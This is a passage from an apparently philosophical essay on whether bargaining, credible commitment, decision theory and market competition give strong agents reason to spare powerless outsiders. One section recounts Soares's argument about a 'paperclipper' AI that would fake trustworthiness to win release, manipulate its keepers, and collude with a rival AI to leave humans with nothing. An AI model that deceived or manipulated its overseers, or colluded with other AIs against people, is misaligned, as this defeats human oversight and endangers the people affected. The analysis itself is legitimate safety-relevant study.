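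A more practical reply is that hardly anyone is as helpless as Little. Poor villagers can hide their crops, work slowly or set fire to a warehouse at night, and a powerful neighbour who knows this has some reason to leave them alone. This means fewer people are outsiders in the strict sense, but it does nothing for those who still are, such as very young children without protectors, and it gives people with a little power only a little protection. Other people may also care about Little and punish Big for harming him. Little's safety then depends on how much they care and how strong they are, just as A's reputation among many partners depended on what those partners valued.

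Big profits from the fire, while A spends some of its surplus on it. But under Gauthier's theory, the victim's interests count in both cases only if the victim can give or withhold something that the stronger party wants.

David Hume described people's relation to such victims in 1751, in section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans but too weak to resist them or make them suffer for any provocation. Hume thought humans would be bound by "the laws of humanity to give gentle usage to these creatures", but would not owe them justice, and that the creatures could not own property against their masters' will. He said humans are plainly in this position with animals.

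Hume applied the idea to human beings too. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position toward them, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. In many nations, he added, men denied women all property, but women could usually win a share of society's rights because they could break up the men's alliance. Hume relied on humanity, a kind of fellow feeling, rather than the advantages of exchange to protect the weakest, but his remark about the Europeans suggests that he did not think it always did.

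### Moehler's guaranteed minimum

Moehler's principle, which secures basic needs before bargaining power divides the rest, gives weak parties more than Nash's solution does. Suppose A and B can earn 100 together, A could earn 40 alone and B nothing, and B needs 35 to live. Nash's solution gives B only 30. Under Moehler's principle, B bargains as if it already had 35. That leaves 25 to split equally, so A gets 52.5 and B gets 47.5. Moehler, in *Contractarianism*, stresses that people must start from this minimum, not just end up with it. If it were only a lower limit on the outcome, B would get exactly 35 and A would get 65. The weakest members of society could then remain at subsistence level and never share in the additional wealth that peace makes possible.

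Moehler argues that strong agents would accept this out of prudence. His agents want lasting peace above all but do not know how strong they will be in future conflicts. Moehler also assumes, following Thomas Hobbes, that people are roughly equal by nature, so even the weakest can be dangerous. Someone who would starve under an agreement will take what he needs by force, so an agreement that lets people starve cannot keep the peace. Moehler thinks this makes his principle self-enforcing. Unlike Gauthier, he does not need agents who can bind themselves to act against their interests.

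Messina and Wiens doubt that rationality alone selects Moehler's principle. In their game, two players, Rowan and Collins, repeatedly choose among three principles: give everything to Rowan, give everything to Collins, or follow Moehler's. If they choose the same principle, they divide the goods accordingly. Otherwise they fight, which destroys some of the goods and leaves each with part of the rest.

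The choice of principles makes a big difference to the outcome. Suppose there are 100 units to divide and a fight would leave each player with 30. A fourth principle could give 60 to Rowan and 40 to Collins. If each expects the other to follow it, neither can gain by switching alone, since switching would lead to a fight and leave them with only 30. The same is true of any split that gives both players at least 30. Instrumental rationality rules out splits that either player would rather fight than accept, but it does not determine which of the remaining splits they adopt.

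Moehler replies that Messina and Wiens have mistaken his aim. He accepts that the standard theory of rational choice, by itself, is compatible with several bargaining principles. In his view, theories like his derive moral rules from rationality together with assumptions about the situation in which people choose, and those assumptions need not be moral. He also complains that the model omits important features of that situation. For example, a player who falls below the minimum may drop out of the game, and lasting peace creates wealth that fighting would destroy. Moehler points to another model, by Alexis Louaas, in which patient players do arrive at his principle.

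Both sides therefore agree that the guaranteed minimum requires more than instrumental rationality. For C, the most important of Moehler's additional assumptions is rough equality, which does not hold between C and A. If the principle covered C, A could not burn the village, because the fire would deprive C of what it needs to live. But Moehler argues for including people on the grounds that they would otherwise be dangerous, or that the strong might one day be in their place. A has neither reason to include C if A knows that C will always be harmless and that A will never be in C's position.

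Moehler intends his principle only for conflicts in which shared moral ideals and every other peaceful method have failed. A society whose members agree on stronger rules can keep them, and those rules may well protect C. If they do, it would be because the members care about C or about the ideals behind the rules.

### People who judge that the powerless are owed something

Psychologists who try to explain moral judgement by bargaining face a similar problem with the powerless. Levine and colleagues propose that people often judge right and wrong by estimating what everyone involved would agree to. Negotiating takes too much time and effort, so people use shortcuts, such as imagining the other side's response or following a rule that has worked before. Levine and colleagues cite experiments in which people who worked together divided resources roughly as Nash's solution predicts and considered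 the result fair.

Levine and colleagues acknowledge cases that fit their theory badly. A worker may accept very low pay and terrible conditions, for example, because the alternatives are even worse. Both sides gain, and Nash's solution predicts that the employer will get the better terms, yet many people think something is wrong with the deal. Many people also think that those with no bargaining power still have basic rights. Levine and colleagues suggest people may have developed rules for dealing with partners and then started applying them to everyone.

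If that is what happens, bargaining could indirectly affect how A uses its surplus. A might leave C alone out of habit, having learned not to burn the property of people it trades with. This habit makes sense for an agent with limited time, since working out who is powerless takes effort and mistakes can hurt the agent. It makes less sense when the agent already knows it is dealing with an outsider and stands to gain a lot by making an exception.

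*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the paper in June 2026. In one of them, *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that ordinary people make many more moral judgements that the theory cannot easily explain than the paper admits. His examples include judgements about animals and future generations. A cow cannot negotiate the terms on which a farmer keeps it, and people born in 2200 cannot repay anyone alive today for leaving them clean water. Someone could represent them in an imaginary negotiation, but they would then be included because the representative cares about them, not because they have any power of their own.

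Other commentators think the theory leaves out something more basic. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argue that strategic self-interest can explain how people judge dealings between unequal parties only if principles of fairness are added. According to Stanford and Poulin, in *The difference between street parking and slavery*, people experience moral obligations as imposed from outside, whereas they know they are free to change the terms of a bargain. *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), the reply to the commentaries, credits the commentators with clarifying the theory's limitations and says the theory has been revised.

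The exchange is about people's judgments, which are weaker evidence of what they will do. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term future, notes that humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day. They argue that victims of discrimination and cruelty won better treatment by protesting, striking and organizing, and that chickens can do none of this. Still, if people sincerely believe that they owe something to animals or to their great-grandchildren, they have a motive that bargaining does not explain. Many human traders would bring that motive to decisions about how to use their surplus, but an agent could lack it and bargain just as well.

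### Paying for restraint

Bargaining can affect how A uses its surplus more directly, because A can sell its restraint. Suppose that burning C's village has a net value of 4 to A, and that C can pay up to 6 to prevent it. Any price between 4 and 6 leaves both better off than if A burned the village. If they settle on *p*, A gains *p* − 4 and C gains 6 − *p*, and the product of these gains is greatest at *p* = 5. C then pays 5 and A spares the village without having become any kinder.

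B could make the same deal on C's behalf. If B would give up as much as 6 to save the village, it could accept 45 of their joint 100 instead of 50, on condition that A leaves C alone. The use of A's last 10 would then be one of the terms of cooperation between A and B. So even when final goals determine how A ranks the uses of its surplus, others can change which use it chooses by making what A receives depend on that choice. This is the strongest argument that cooperation affects how agents use their surplus.

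Trade protects C only if C or somebody who cares about it is willing and able to pay A. If C owns nothing and nobody else cares about it, there is no deal, however much its people would suffer. If C owns only 3, A will burn the village for a pleasure worth 4, because C can't offer more than it owns, although the villagers may lose everything they have. A C that can pay is no longer an outsider in the strict sense, since it can reward A.

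When people with different values do have something to offer, they may gain a great deal by trading. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Annie, who cares about recycling, and Bob, who cares about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. They also imagine a distant future in which most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of society and a few want to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have our galaxy and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, so each group would get nearly everything it wants.

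Such trades work best when one side is easy to satisfy or when both can get what they want from the same resources. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they may be able to create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Both sides gain much less from trade if each always wants more and has its own very specific use for every resource. Suppose that A wants as many monuments as possible, B wants as many wells, and a coin buys either one monument or one well. Every coin A spends on a well means one fewer monument, and B can offer in return only money that it would rather spend on wells. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that two people devoted to different gods, despite their apparent similarity, may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist, because no act of worship can serve both gods.

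MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them will hold the right moral views and bargain on behalf of those views. If A and B are the only traders, for example, C depends on one of them caring about it. A majority could also ban something that a minority values highly, even if the majority has little interest in it.

The possibility of payment also creates a reason to make threats. Suppose that A has no wish to burn the village and would lose 1 by doing so. Without a threat, A would leave C alone for nothing. But if A can commit itself to starting the fire unless C pays, the disagreement point becomes a loss of 1 for A and 6 for C. Nash's solution then maximizes (*p* + 1)(6 − *p*), and C pays 2.5. A has to convince C that it would start the fire despite the loss, a kind of self-binding that Thomas Schelling studied. If A can do this,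 C's ability to pay gives A a new use for its surplus.

A trader who wants to burn the village can charge even more. In the earlier example, A wanted to burn it and earned 5, while the trader who had to rely on a threat earned 2.5. Paying people not to cause harm therefore rewards them for wanting to cause it, and a trader who does not care about C would profit from pretending to hate it.

People who care most about others are especially vulnerable to extortion. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources for purposes he considers worthless. Whatever Bob does, he may well end up with a world he thinks is worse than if Alice had never existed. If those with the best moral views are also the least willing to make threats, they could lose most of their resources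 to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

On moral views that give more weight to bad things than to good ones, carrying out even a few threats could do great damage. For instance, if resources used to cause harm do fifty times as much bad as they could have done good, then using 2 per cent of all resources to carry out threats would more than cancel out the good done with the other 98 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they have not studied threats in depth and that there is little public writing about them. They think it is worth giving up a lot to prevent such threats, but they doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that could reliably do so, or that such a system would last.

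Whether a rich friend makes C better off therefore depends on what A wants. If A wants to burn the village, a friend who can pay A not to may be C's only protection. If A doesn't care about C and wants only money, A has a reason to threaten C only if someone would pay to save it, so the friend's concern puts C at risk.

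## Credible commitment in promises, threats and dispositions

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) treats threats and promises as uses of the same power, the power to give up some of one's own freedom where others can see it. A trader with this power can demand payment from a village by committing to burn it unless it pays, and can borrow money by committing to repay it.

In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer declares that he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller knows what the house is worth to him and doesn't believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 he would now lose $2,000, so he would rather walk away, and the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

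Promises work in a similar way. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because few people would lend to a company they could not take to court. Suppose A and B, before playing the one-off prisoner's dilemma, each leave a deposit of 2.5 with a third person, who keeps it if the depositor cheats. Cheating an honest partner now brings 2.5 instead of 5, and cheating a cheat brings −1.5 instead of 1. Honesty is better in both cases, so both traders are honest and get 3 each.

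The same third person could hold a deposit to make a threat credible. Suppose again that A would lose 1 by burning C's village. A leaves 2.5 with the third person, who will keep it if C refuses to pay and A still spares the village. After a refusal, A would lose 1 by starting the fire and 2.5 by not starting it, so C should believe the threat. Schelling points out that someone who makes such a threat never has a reason of their own to carry it out. The threatener gains from being bound to the threat, and doesn't have to carry it out if it works.

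A commitment changes an agent's incentives for the acts it covers and leaves its other incentives as they were. If A posts a deposit that it will lose by cheating B, the deposit gives A no new reason to spend its surplus on a hospital rather than spend it on a monument or burn it. Similarly, lenders who can count on repayment don't need to ask what the money is for. British governments in the eighteenth century used their good credit largely to pay for wars.

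Partners can promise each other acts that affect outsiders. Schelling imagines two parties who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did the same. Each is afraid of paying first, so they divide the gift into small instalments and neither risks more than one at a time. A and B could use this method to fund a hospital in C's village or an attack on the village. It requires only two parties who want the result and can see whether the other has paid.

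Some commitments have effects that nobody intended. Schelling says that two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to destroy its usefulness altogether. If A could reassure B only by scrapping its warships, C would be safer too, although neither trader intended this. But if A could reassure B only by keeping an army ready to defend B, A could also use that army to attack C.

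The ability to commit can matter a great deal to the weak. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will talk. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, but neither can make the promise binding unless the prisoner has a secret of his own to confess. Villagers who have seen A commit a crime might be in the same position. They are not strictly outsiders, because they could hurt A by talking, which is why A might want to get rid of them.

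### Feelings as commitments

Schelling also noticed that a person might make a threat believable by seeming too vengeful to care how much carrying it out would hurt him, and that this is easiest for people who really are vengeful. He wrote that a man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

The economist Robert Frank developed a similar idea into a theory of the emotions in *Passions within Reason* (1988). In one of his examples, Smith wants to steal a briefcase worth $200 from Jones. Taking Smith to court would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings. If Smith believes that Jones thinks only about money, he will expect to get away with stealing it. If he believes that Jones would be angry enough to sue at a loss, he will leave it alone, and Jones will keep the briefcase without having to sue.

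Guilt and loyalty can support promises as anger supports threats. Suppose A could cheat B without anyone finding out, so that reputation gives A no reason to be honest. If the guilt would be as bad for A as losing 2.5, A will be honest for the same reason as a trader who has left a deposit. B would benefit from choosing such a partner if it could recognize one. Frank thought that people often can, because feelings show in the face and voice and are hard to fake. In an experiment he ran with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, strangers who had talked for half an hour could predict better than chance who would cheat in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

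If Frank is right, the need for trust favours agents who care about more than their own gain. That challenges premise 4, according to which cooperating does not supply final goals.

However, B only needs A to feel enough guilt about cheating B to outweigh the 2 that A would gain, regardless of how A would feel about burning C's village. B might even prefer a partner with narrow sympathies. If A cared as much about C as about B, it might respond to a famine by giving C the grain it had promised to B.

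Frank's best reason for thinking that the feeling would spread is that people cannot easily switch it on and off. He argues that travellers tip in restaurants they will never visit again because they are keeping up an honest disposition, which they need elsewhere and which a habit of making exceptions would weaken. If B can judge A only by its general character, then A may need to be decent in general, and C may benefit. But the waiter has just served the traveller, who knows the custom and would feel that he had broken a bargain by leaving nothing, whereas C has done nothing for A. Someone can be scrupulous about repaying every service and still feel no guilt about giving nothing to a stranger who never provided one.

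An agent that could choose its feelings would have a reason to keep them narrow. If Schelling's buyer liked the house because it was close to his business, he could also make his price limit believable by moving the business, so that the house really would be worth only $16,000 to him. But he would be no better off than if he had paid the full price. Similarly, if A made itself love everyone in order to win B's trust, it would spend its last 10 on C, and nobody would build the monument that A wants now. If A made itself loyal to B alone, it would win the same trust and give up less of what it wants now.

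Better ways of inspecting motives could therefore be bad for C. A partner that can only guess at A's motives may look for a generally good character. But Bostrom imagines agents letting others verify their goals, and a partner that could inspect A's motives directly in this way would need to find only a firm disposition to keep promises. It would look for kindness to outsiders only if it cared about those outsiders itself.

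Where people can fake good feelings, the need for trust does not even guarantee that partners have them. Suppose that anyone can seem sincere unless a partner pays 0.2 to check, and that a trader who stays at home gets 1. A sincere trader who deals with a faker gets 0, so checking saves him 1 for each faker he meets and is worthwhile only if more than one trader in five is a faker. While fakers are rarer than that, nobody checks, and their numbers grow because they take 5 from every sincere trader they meet. Once they exceed one in five, every sincere trader checks, so fakers have to stay at home and their numbers fall. The market therefore settles at about one faker in five. Frank similarly concluded that honest and dishonest people would coexist when checking is costly. Gauthier's constrained maximizers also depended on recognizing one another.

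### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Some decision theorists think that agents can have a reason to cooperate without deposits, feelings or a reputation to protect, as long as they reason alike. Suppose that A plays the one-off prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The copy is in another room, has the same information, and cares only about its own payoff, as A does. A gets more by cheating whatever the copy does, but the copy will reason as A does and make the same decision. They will therefore get 3 each if they are honest or 1 each if they cheat, so A can expect more if it is honest.

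Under causal decision theory, A should cheat, because only an act's effects count and A's choice has no effect on the copy. Under evidential decision theory, A should be honest, because what A's choice would indicate about the copy's choice also counts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the risks of advanced AI, reach the same answer with functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. In *Notes on Can you control the past*, Soares distinguishes the person who feels the wind on their face from the procedure that person applies to a simple, abstract problem. Someone far away could share the procedure and nothing else.

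The other player need not be a perfect copy. If it makes the same choice as A with probability *q*, an evidential reasoner expects 3*q* from honesty and 5(1 − *q*) + *q* from cheating. Honesty is better when *q* is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation "superrationality". Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a version of a game that Hofstadter tried on his friends and colleagues. Each of 20 players can either give $2 to every other player or take $5. If they all give, they get $38 each, and if they all take, they get $5 each. In Hofstadter's experiment, 14 people chose the selfish option and six cooperated. One of the six explained that he did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, which is a concern for reputation rather than superrational reasoning.

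Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both it and a second box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30 per cent of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20 per cent favoured taking one. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, argues that their theory is wrong.

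Even a causal decision theorist would sometimes choose to become more cooperative. If an agent learns today that someone will copy it tonight and make it play against the copy tomorrow, it can commit now to cooperating, and the copy will inherit the commitment. But Oesterheld points out that this does not cover agents who already exist elsewhere, because the commitment has no effect on them. Similarly, DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that an agent may do well to commit itself when this changes what others predict, but it does not follow that it will act the same way when nobody's prediction depends on it. If acting that way uses up resources, agents that do so may lose out to agents that don't.

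### Partners one never meets

Oesterheld doubts that superrationality matters much between people on Earth, who are few and seldom similar enough. He applies it to a universe, or a set of universes, large enough to contain a vast number of agents who reason as we do but whom we can never reach. With so many agents, cooperation can be worthwhile even if each is only weakly similar to us. In the 20-player game, a player gives up $5 by cooperating and would get $2 from each of the 19 others who cooperated, so cooperation pays if it makes each of them about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate. With a million other players, 0.00025 percentage points would be enough.

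Oesterheld gives the example of someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 to people with her values, or build a happy, artistic and curious society, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value those things. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art lives in a world full of art and misery, and could relieve the misery with few resources. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too. He concludes that all such agents should adopt the same compromise, a weighted sum of what each values, and pursue it wherever they are.

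This would undermine premises 1 and 2. Nobody has to observe A's conduct, and pretending to help would be useless, since it would be evidence that others are pretending too. The agent that A helps also doesn't need to be able to help A. Oesterheld imagines an advanced civilization that discovers a primitive, poorly defended one. Its advisers recommend destroying the primitive civilization and taking its resources. But the advanced civilization may itself be weak compared with others it has not met, and its sparing weaker civilizations is evidence that stronger ones will spare it. This would give A a reason to leave C alone even if nobody in the market cared about C and nobody was watching.

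The reason weakens if A knows how strong it is relative to others. Oesterheld describes a line of players who can each give $5 to the next player or keep $2. If they don't know their positions, each probably has someone behind him who reasons as he does, so giving is better. If they do know, the first player has nobody behind him, so he keeps the $2. The second player can work this out, so he also keeps the $2, and so on down the line. A civilization that knew it was the strongest would be in the first player's position.

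Oesterheld's way around this is for agents to be "updateless", which means they follow the policy they would have chosen before they learned their position. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, paying only costs you $100, but an updateless agent still pays. The strongest civilization would likewise have to show mercy even when this could no longer benefit it, because it would have chosen that policy before it knew how strong it was.

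Even then, superrationality does not protect everyone. Oesterheld argues that superrational cooperators need to help only one another, since leaving out everybody else does not make their fellow cooperators more likely to leave them out. He recognizes that this conflicts with ordinary moral judgement. His example is Alice, who would cheat her own copy but whose capacity to suffer still seems to matter. He also suspects that most people do not reason superrationally, in which case most villagers would be in Alice's position, as would infants and animals.

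They could still benefit if enough of the cooperators cared about them, because the compromise would then include their welfare, just as C was safer when B cared about it. But superrationality does not make anyone care. Oesterheld notes that Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik agree that such considerations matter, yet have very different values. He also imagines a group of pure sadists playing Hofstadter's game. If the payoffs were opportunities to torture, they would torture more people by cooperating.

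Oesterheld compares an agent that cooperates in this way to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic because her neighbours punish people who don't. The egoist acts on new goals only because this serves the ones she already had. Oesterheld does not claim that this kind of cooperation is real altruism.

### Norms among strangers

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, has proposed what he calls "acausal normalcy", where "acausal" means without any physical contact. In stories about trade between distant civilizations, each civilization usually simulates the other. Critch thinks it would be more efficient for the civilizations to reason about which norms almost everyone would accept, and that human moral philosophers have long done something like this.

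He uses a theorem called Payor's Lemma to show that such reasoning need not be circular. Let *x* be the claim that all the civilizations follow some norm, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. Suppose that they will follow the norm if they can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true, which in symbols is □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. By ordinary logic, *x* implies □*x* → *x*, so if they could prove *x*, they could also prove □*x* → *x*, and by the supposition they would follow the norm. This proves □*x* → *x*. They have therefore met the condition in the supposition, so they all follow the norm, and none of them had to simulate any of the others.

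The proof works for any *x*, whether a norm of helping the weak or a norm of trampling their crops. Like the folk theorem, it allows many possible rules, so something else must determine which one the civilizations agree on.

Critch expects norms about boundaries, such as skin, garden fences and national borders, to be popular. Under these norms, others should cross a boundary only with consent, so A should not burn C's village. His reason is that boundaries are fundamental to the existence of anything that could have norms, but he leaves a full argument for later. He also leaves open whether a civilization would value the norms for their own sake or as a means. If it valued them only as a means, it would have reason to keep them only if it had something to lose by breaking them.

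One reader objected that a being that knows it has no equal would probably have no interest in such norms. The stronger a being is, the less it has to fear from invasion, so weaker beings gain most from a rule against it. The reader thought uncertainty about who is strongest would help only partly, so the norms of powerful beings might matter more. Critch does not expect these norms to be compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically, and he says they are not enough to save humanity from atrocities or extinction.

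### An agent that wants only paperclips

Soares has argued at greater length against expecting kindness from agents that reason in this way. His example is a "paperclipper", an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it uses logical decision theory, his name for the finished version of theories like functional decision theory, it will cooperate with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma because this produces more paperclips. It has no liking for cooperation and feels no kinship with others who reason as it does. It would normally cheat against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because nothing it does will change what is written there.

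Some people hope that an AI that only wants to make paperclips would leave humanity a few stars in return for having created it. For that to be a trade, humans would have to release the AI only if it was going to leave them the stars. Soares thinks that humans would release it either way. In that case, the AI gains nothing by leaving them any stars, and it will use them all for paperclips.

Soares then supposes that humans do control the release and demand half the universe in return. They would have to distinguish an AI that will hand over half from one that will not. An AI that cheats them gets twice as many paperclips, so it has a strong incentive to look honest, and humans who release an AI because it seems fairly trustworthy would release cheats as well. Soares adds that anyone who could check an AI's intentions for the distant future this reliably could probably build one that was good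 to begin with. He thinks the AI would most likely manipulate its keepers long before any of this mattered.

The paperclipper is thus an updated version of Frank's faker, and Soares's argument depends on humans being unable to tell that it is faking. Noosphere89 (2022) disputes this in *Logical Decision Theories*, on the grounds that AI is unlikely to improve itself very suddenly, that confining it is easier than Soares believes, and that researchers will probably find ways to get a system to reveal what it knows. Human choices could then depend on the AI's intentions, which would give the AI a reason to keep its bargain. Humans would be protected because they had something to trade and could check that the AI had kept its side, but anyone with neither advantage would not be.

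Noosphere89 also argues that an infinite universe contains infinitely many human civilizations and infinitely many unfriendly AIs, so the two sides should be equally strong and split everything in half. The commenter interstice objects that dividing one infinity by another gives no definite answer. One could match each human civilization with a single AI or with a thousand, and use up both groups either way. Interstice prefers to give the groups different weights, which could leave them with unequal bargaining power.

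Other readers of Soares's argument proposed a trade between branches of the universe. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into branches, and humans might keep control of AI in some of them. Those humans could make paperclips in their branch if the paperclipper spared the humans in its own. One reply was that the humans making the paperclips would gain nothing, since they could use the same resources for themselves.

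Whether that is right depends on how much people value additional resources. Suppose that there are two branches of equal size, and that the paperclipper values every part of each equally. If humans do too, neither side gains from exchanging half of one branch for half of the other, and any resources used to arrange the trade make it a loss. But suppose that humans value what people have in each branch at the square root of the amount. Keeping the whole of one branch is then worth 1 to them. If they give up half of it and get two fifths of the other, they have √0.5 + √0.4, or about 1.34. The paperclipper has 1.1 branches instead of 1. One commenter thought that the value humans place on additional resources does decline like this, and far more steeply.

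The survivors would also have to know what to offer. An AI in another branch might want gold obelisks instead of paperclips, and survivors who could not tell would have to split their offer among many possible goals. Soares raises a similar difficulty for the hope that an AI might behave well because it suspects it is in a simulation whose creators reward kindness. He asks why the creators should reward kindness and not, say, the production of corkscrews. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* more optimistically suggests that such trade needs only some powerful agents with the right decision theory, and that even causal decision theorists could trade through simulations. It also mentions that the danger of threats might deter many civilizations.

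All these trades require somebody who cares about the victims to give up resources for them. Soares accepts that kind aliens might buy stored copies of human minds from a paperclipper, but he says that humans would then owe their survival to the aliens' compassion, not to the AI's decision theory.

One commenter hoped for something that would not depend on a benefactor. A fully updateless agent might reason from a point before it knew which agent it would be, and choose a policy fair to all the agents it could have been. Unlike Gauthier's bargainers, it would then be behind something like Rawls's veil of ignorance. Another commenter asked why an agent that already knows what it values would do that. The paperclipper, from its present point of view, would be giving up paperclips for the sake of creatures it might have been but is not. The first commenter agreed that this was unlikely, and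 had offered it only as the most plausible way for such a theory to lead to a good result.

Better cooperation among AIs could also leave humans with less. Another commenter imagined humans who refuse to release an AI that wants paperclips unless it gives them half the universe. A rival laboratory will later release a second AI, which wants staples and would get hardly any under this deal. The first AI could offer to turn the humans down if the second agreed to make three quarters of everything into paperclips and one quarter into staples. Both AIs would then get more than under the humans' deal, and the humans would get nothing. The two AIs would need to trust each other, so the better they were at making credible commitments, the more easily they could leave the humans out.

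The most persistent disagreement is about whether an AI would give humans a very small share of its resources. One critic accepts that decision theory will not get humans a large part of the universe, but thinks that even an AI with alien goals is fairly likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want. Soares replies that an AI could make a great many paperclips from a single star system, and that a superintelligence could become almost certain that humans had never made its release conditional on getting something in return. The critic's estimate requires either a trading partner who values human lives a little more than the AI values the paperclips it would forgo, or an AI that wants something besides paperclips. The critic also warns that an AI willing to spend that much on humans might still kill hundreds of millions of them, for example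 in a conflict over who is in control.

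## Whether competition leaves any surplus to spend

Premise 3 is that A has something left to spend, which it needs if it is to choose between the hospital, the monument and the fire. Competition might leave it with nothing. A rival that cared only about growth would put its last 10 back into carts and stock, and would have more to trade with next season. If such rivals eventually drive everyone else out of business, no surviving trader has a surplus, and what traders must do to stay in business determines everything they do.

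Suppose two traders each start with a capital of 100 and earn 10 per cent on it every season after paying their costs. One reinvests all its profit. The other spends a fifth of its profit on monuments, so its capital grows by 8 per cent a season instead of 10. After 100 seasons the first trader has about six times as much capital as the second, and after 250 seasons nearly a hundred times as much.

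But the monument builder is also far richer than when it started. Its capital grew about 2,200-fold in the first 100 seasons, and its spending on monuments grew in proportion. Competition can remove its surplus only if its rival's growth hurts it, for example by pushing down the price of what they both sell until trade brings in no more than it costs. A trader that keeps building monuments then has to pay for them out of its capital, which eventually runs out.

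Alexander (2014) warns in *Meditations on Moloch* that wherever agents compete, some may gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value, and the others must then do the same or lose out. In one of his examples, rats on an island have time for art while food is plentiful. Once the island is full, rats that spend all their time looking for food survive more often than the artists. The blogger thezvi, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, describes this as a permanent trap in which only rats that do nothing but compete and consume survive. Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold the process back, but he fears that technology will weaken all of them.

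In a 2009 essay, the economist Robin Hanson called the present a "dream time". Our distant ancestors lived close to subsistence, and he expects our distant descendants to do the same, but people in rich countries today can survive while acting on false beliefs and odd values. First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association* quotes his prediction that our descendants will notice the vast sums we spent on medicine that did not make us healthier and education that did not make us more productive. People who can afford so much useless medicine have a surplus, so Hanson's view supports premise 3 for the present, but it also suggests that the premise may be false of most agents who have ever lived or ever will.

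### What a firm needs to survive

Economists often trace the selection argument to Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Alchian wanted to explain how economists could predict what firms do when managers know too little to work out the most profitable course. He imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Someone who knows where the petrol is can predict which road will still have traffic on it, although none of the travellers chose their road for its petrol. He argued that markets select profitable firms in the same way, whatever their owners intended.

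Alchian wrote that surviving firms need "realized positive profits", and that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". If a firm can earn 10 per cent on its capital and its best rival earns and reinvests 4 per cent, the firm can spend more than half of its profit on monuments and still grow as fast as the rival. This requirement is weaker than a common reading of his argument, which says that surviving firms come close to making as much profit as possible. Econlib's short biography, *Armen A. Alchian*, summarizes the argument that way. If that reading were right, a firm that spent much on anything else would soon be gone.

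Alchian also doubted that firms would gradually reach maximum profit. He compared them to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it would first have to go down. Conditions also change before a firm can tell whether its last experiment worked. Many firms therefore copy whatever seems to have succeeded elsewhere, and may copy a rival's wasteful habits along with its good ones.

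Long survival doesn't prove that a firm wastes nothing, either. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players passed their games on to their heirs, about a dozen games would still be going after a thousand years. A trading house that has built monuments for a century may likewise have survived by luck, and nobody can tell without knowing how many similar houses failed.

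Many economists nonetheless assume much more than Alchian did. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, note that most economic models assume that firms maximize profits and fully know their technology and prices. In a model that also lets new firms enter freely, A's last 10 would soon disappear. How closely real markets resemble such models is an empirical question.

### Prejudice as something employers pay for

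Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) treats prejudice as a taste that employers pay to indulge. An employer who dislikes a group gives up profit to avoid hiring its members, just as A gives up money to have a monument. If competition removes surplus, employers should be unable to afford this, so we can test whether it does by looking at whether discrimination survives in competitive markets.

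Suppose a bank needs ten clerks, and men's wages are 12 each while equally skilled women's are 10. The bank has 130 left after its other expenses. An owner who hires only women pays 100 and keeps 30. An owner who insists on men pays 120 and keeps 10, so his prejudice costs him 20. He can go on doing this indefinitely if no competitor forces him to cut costs.

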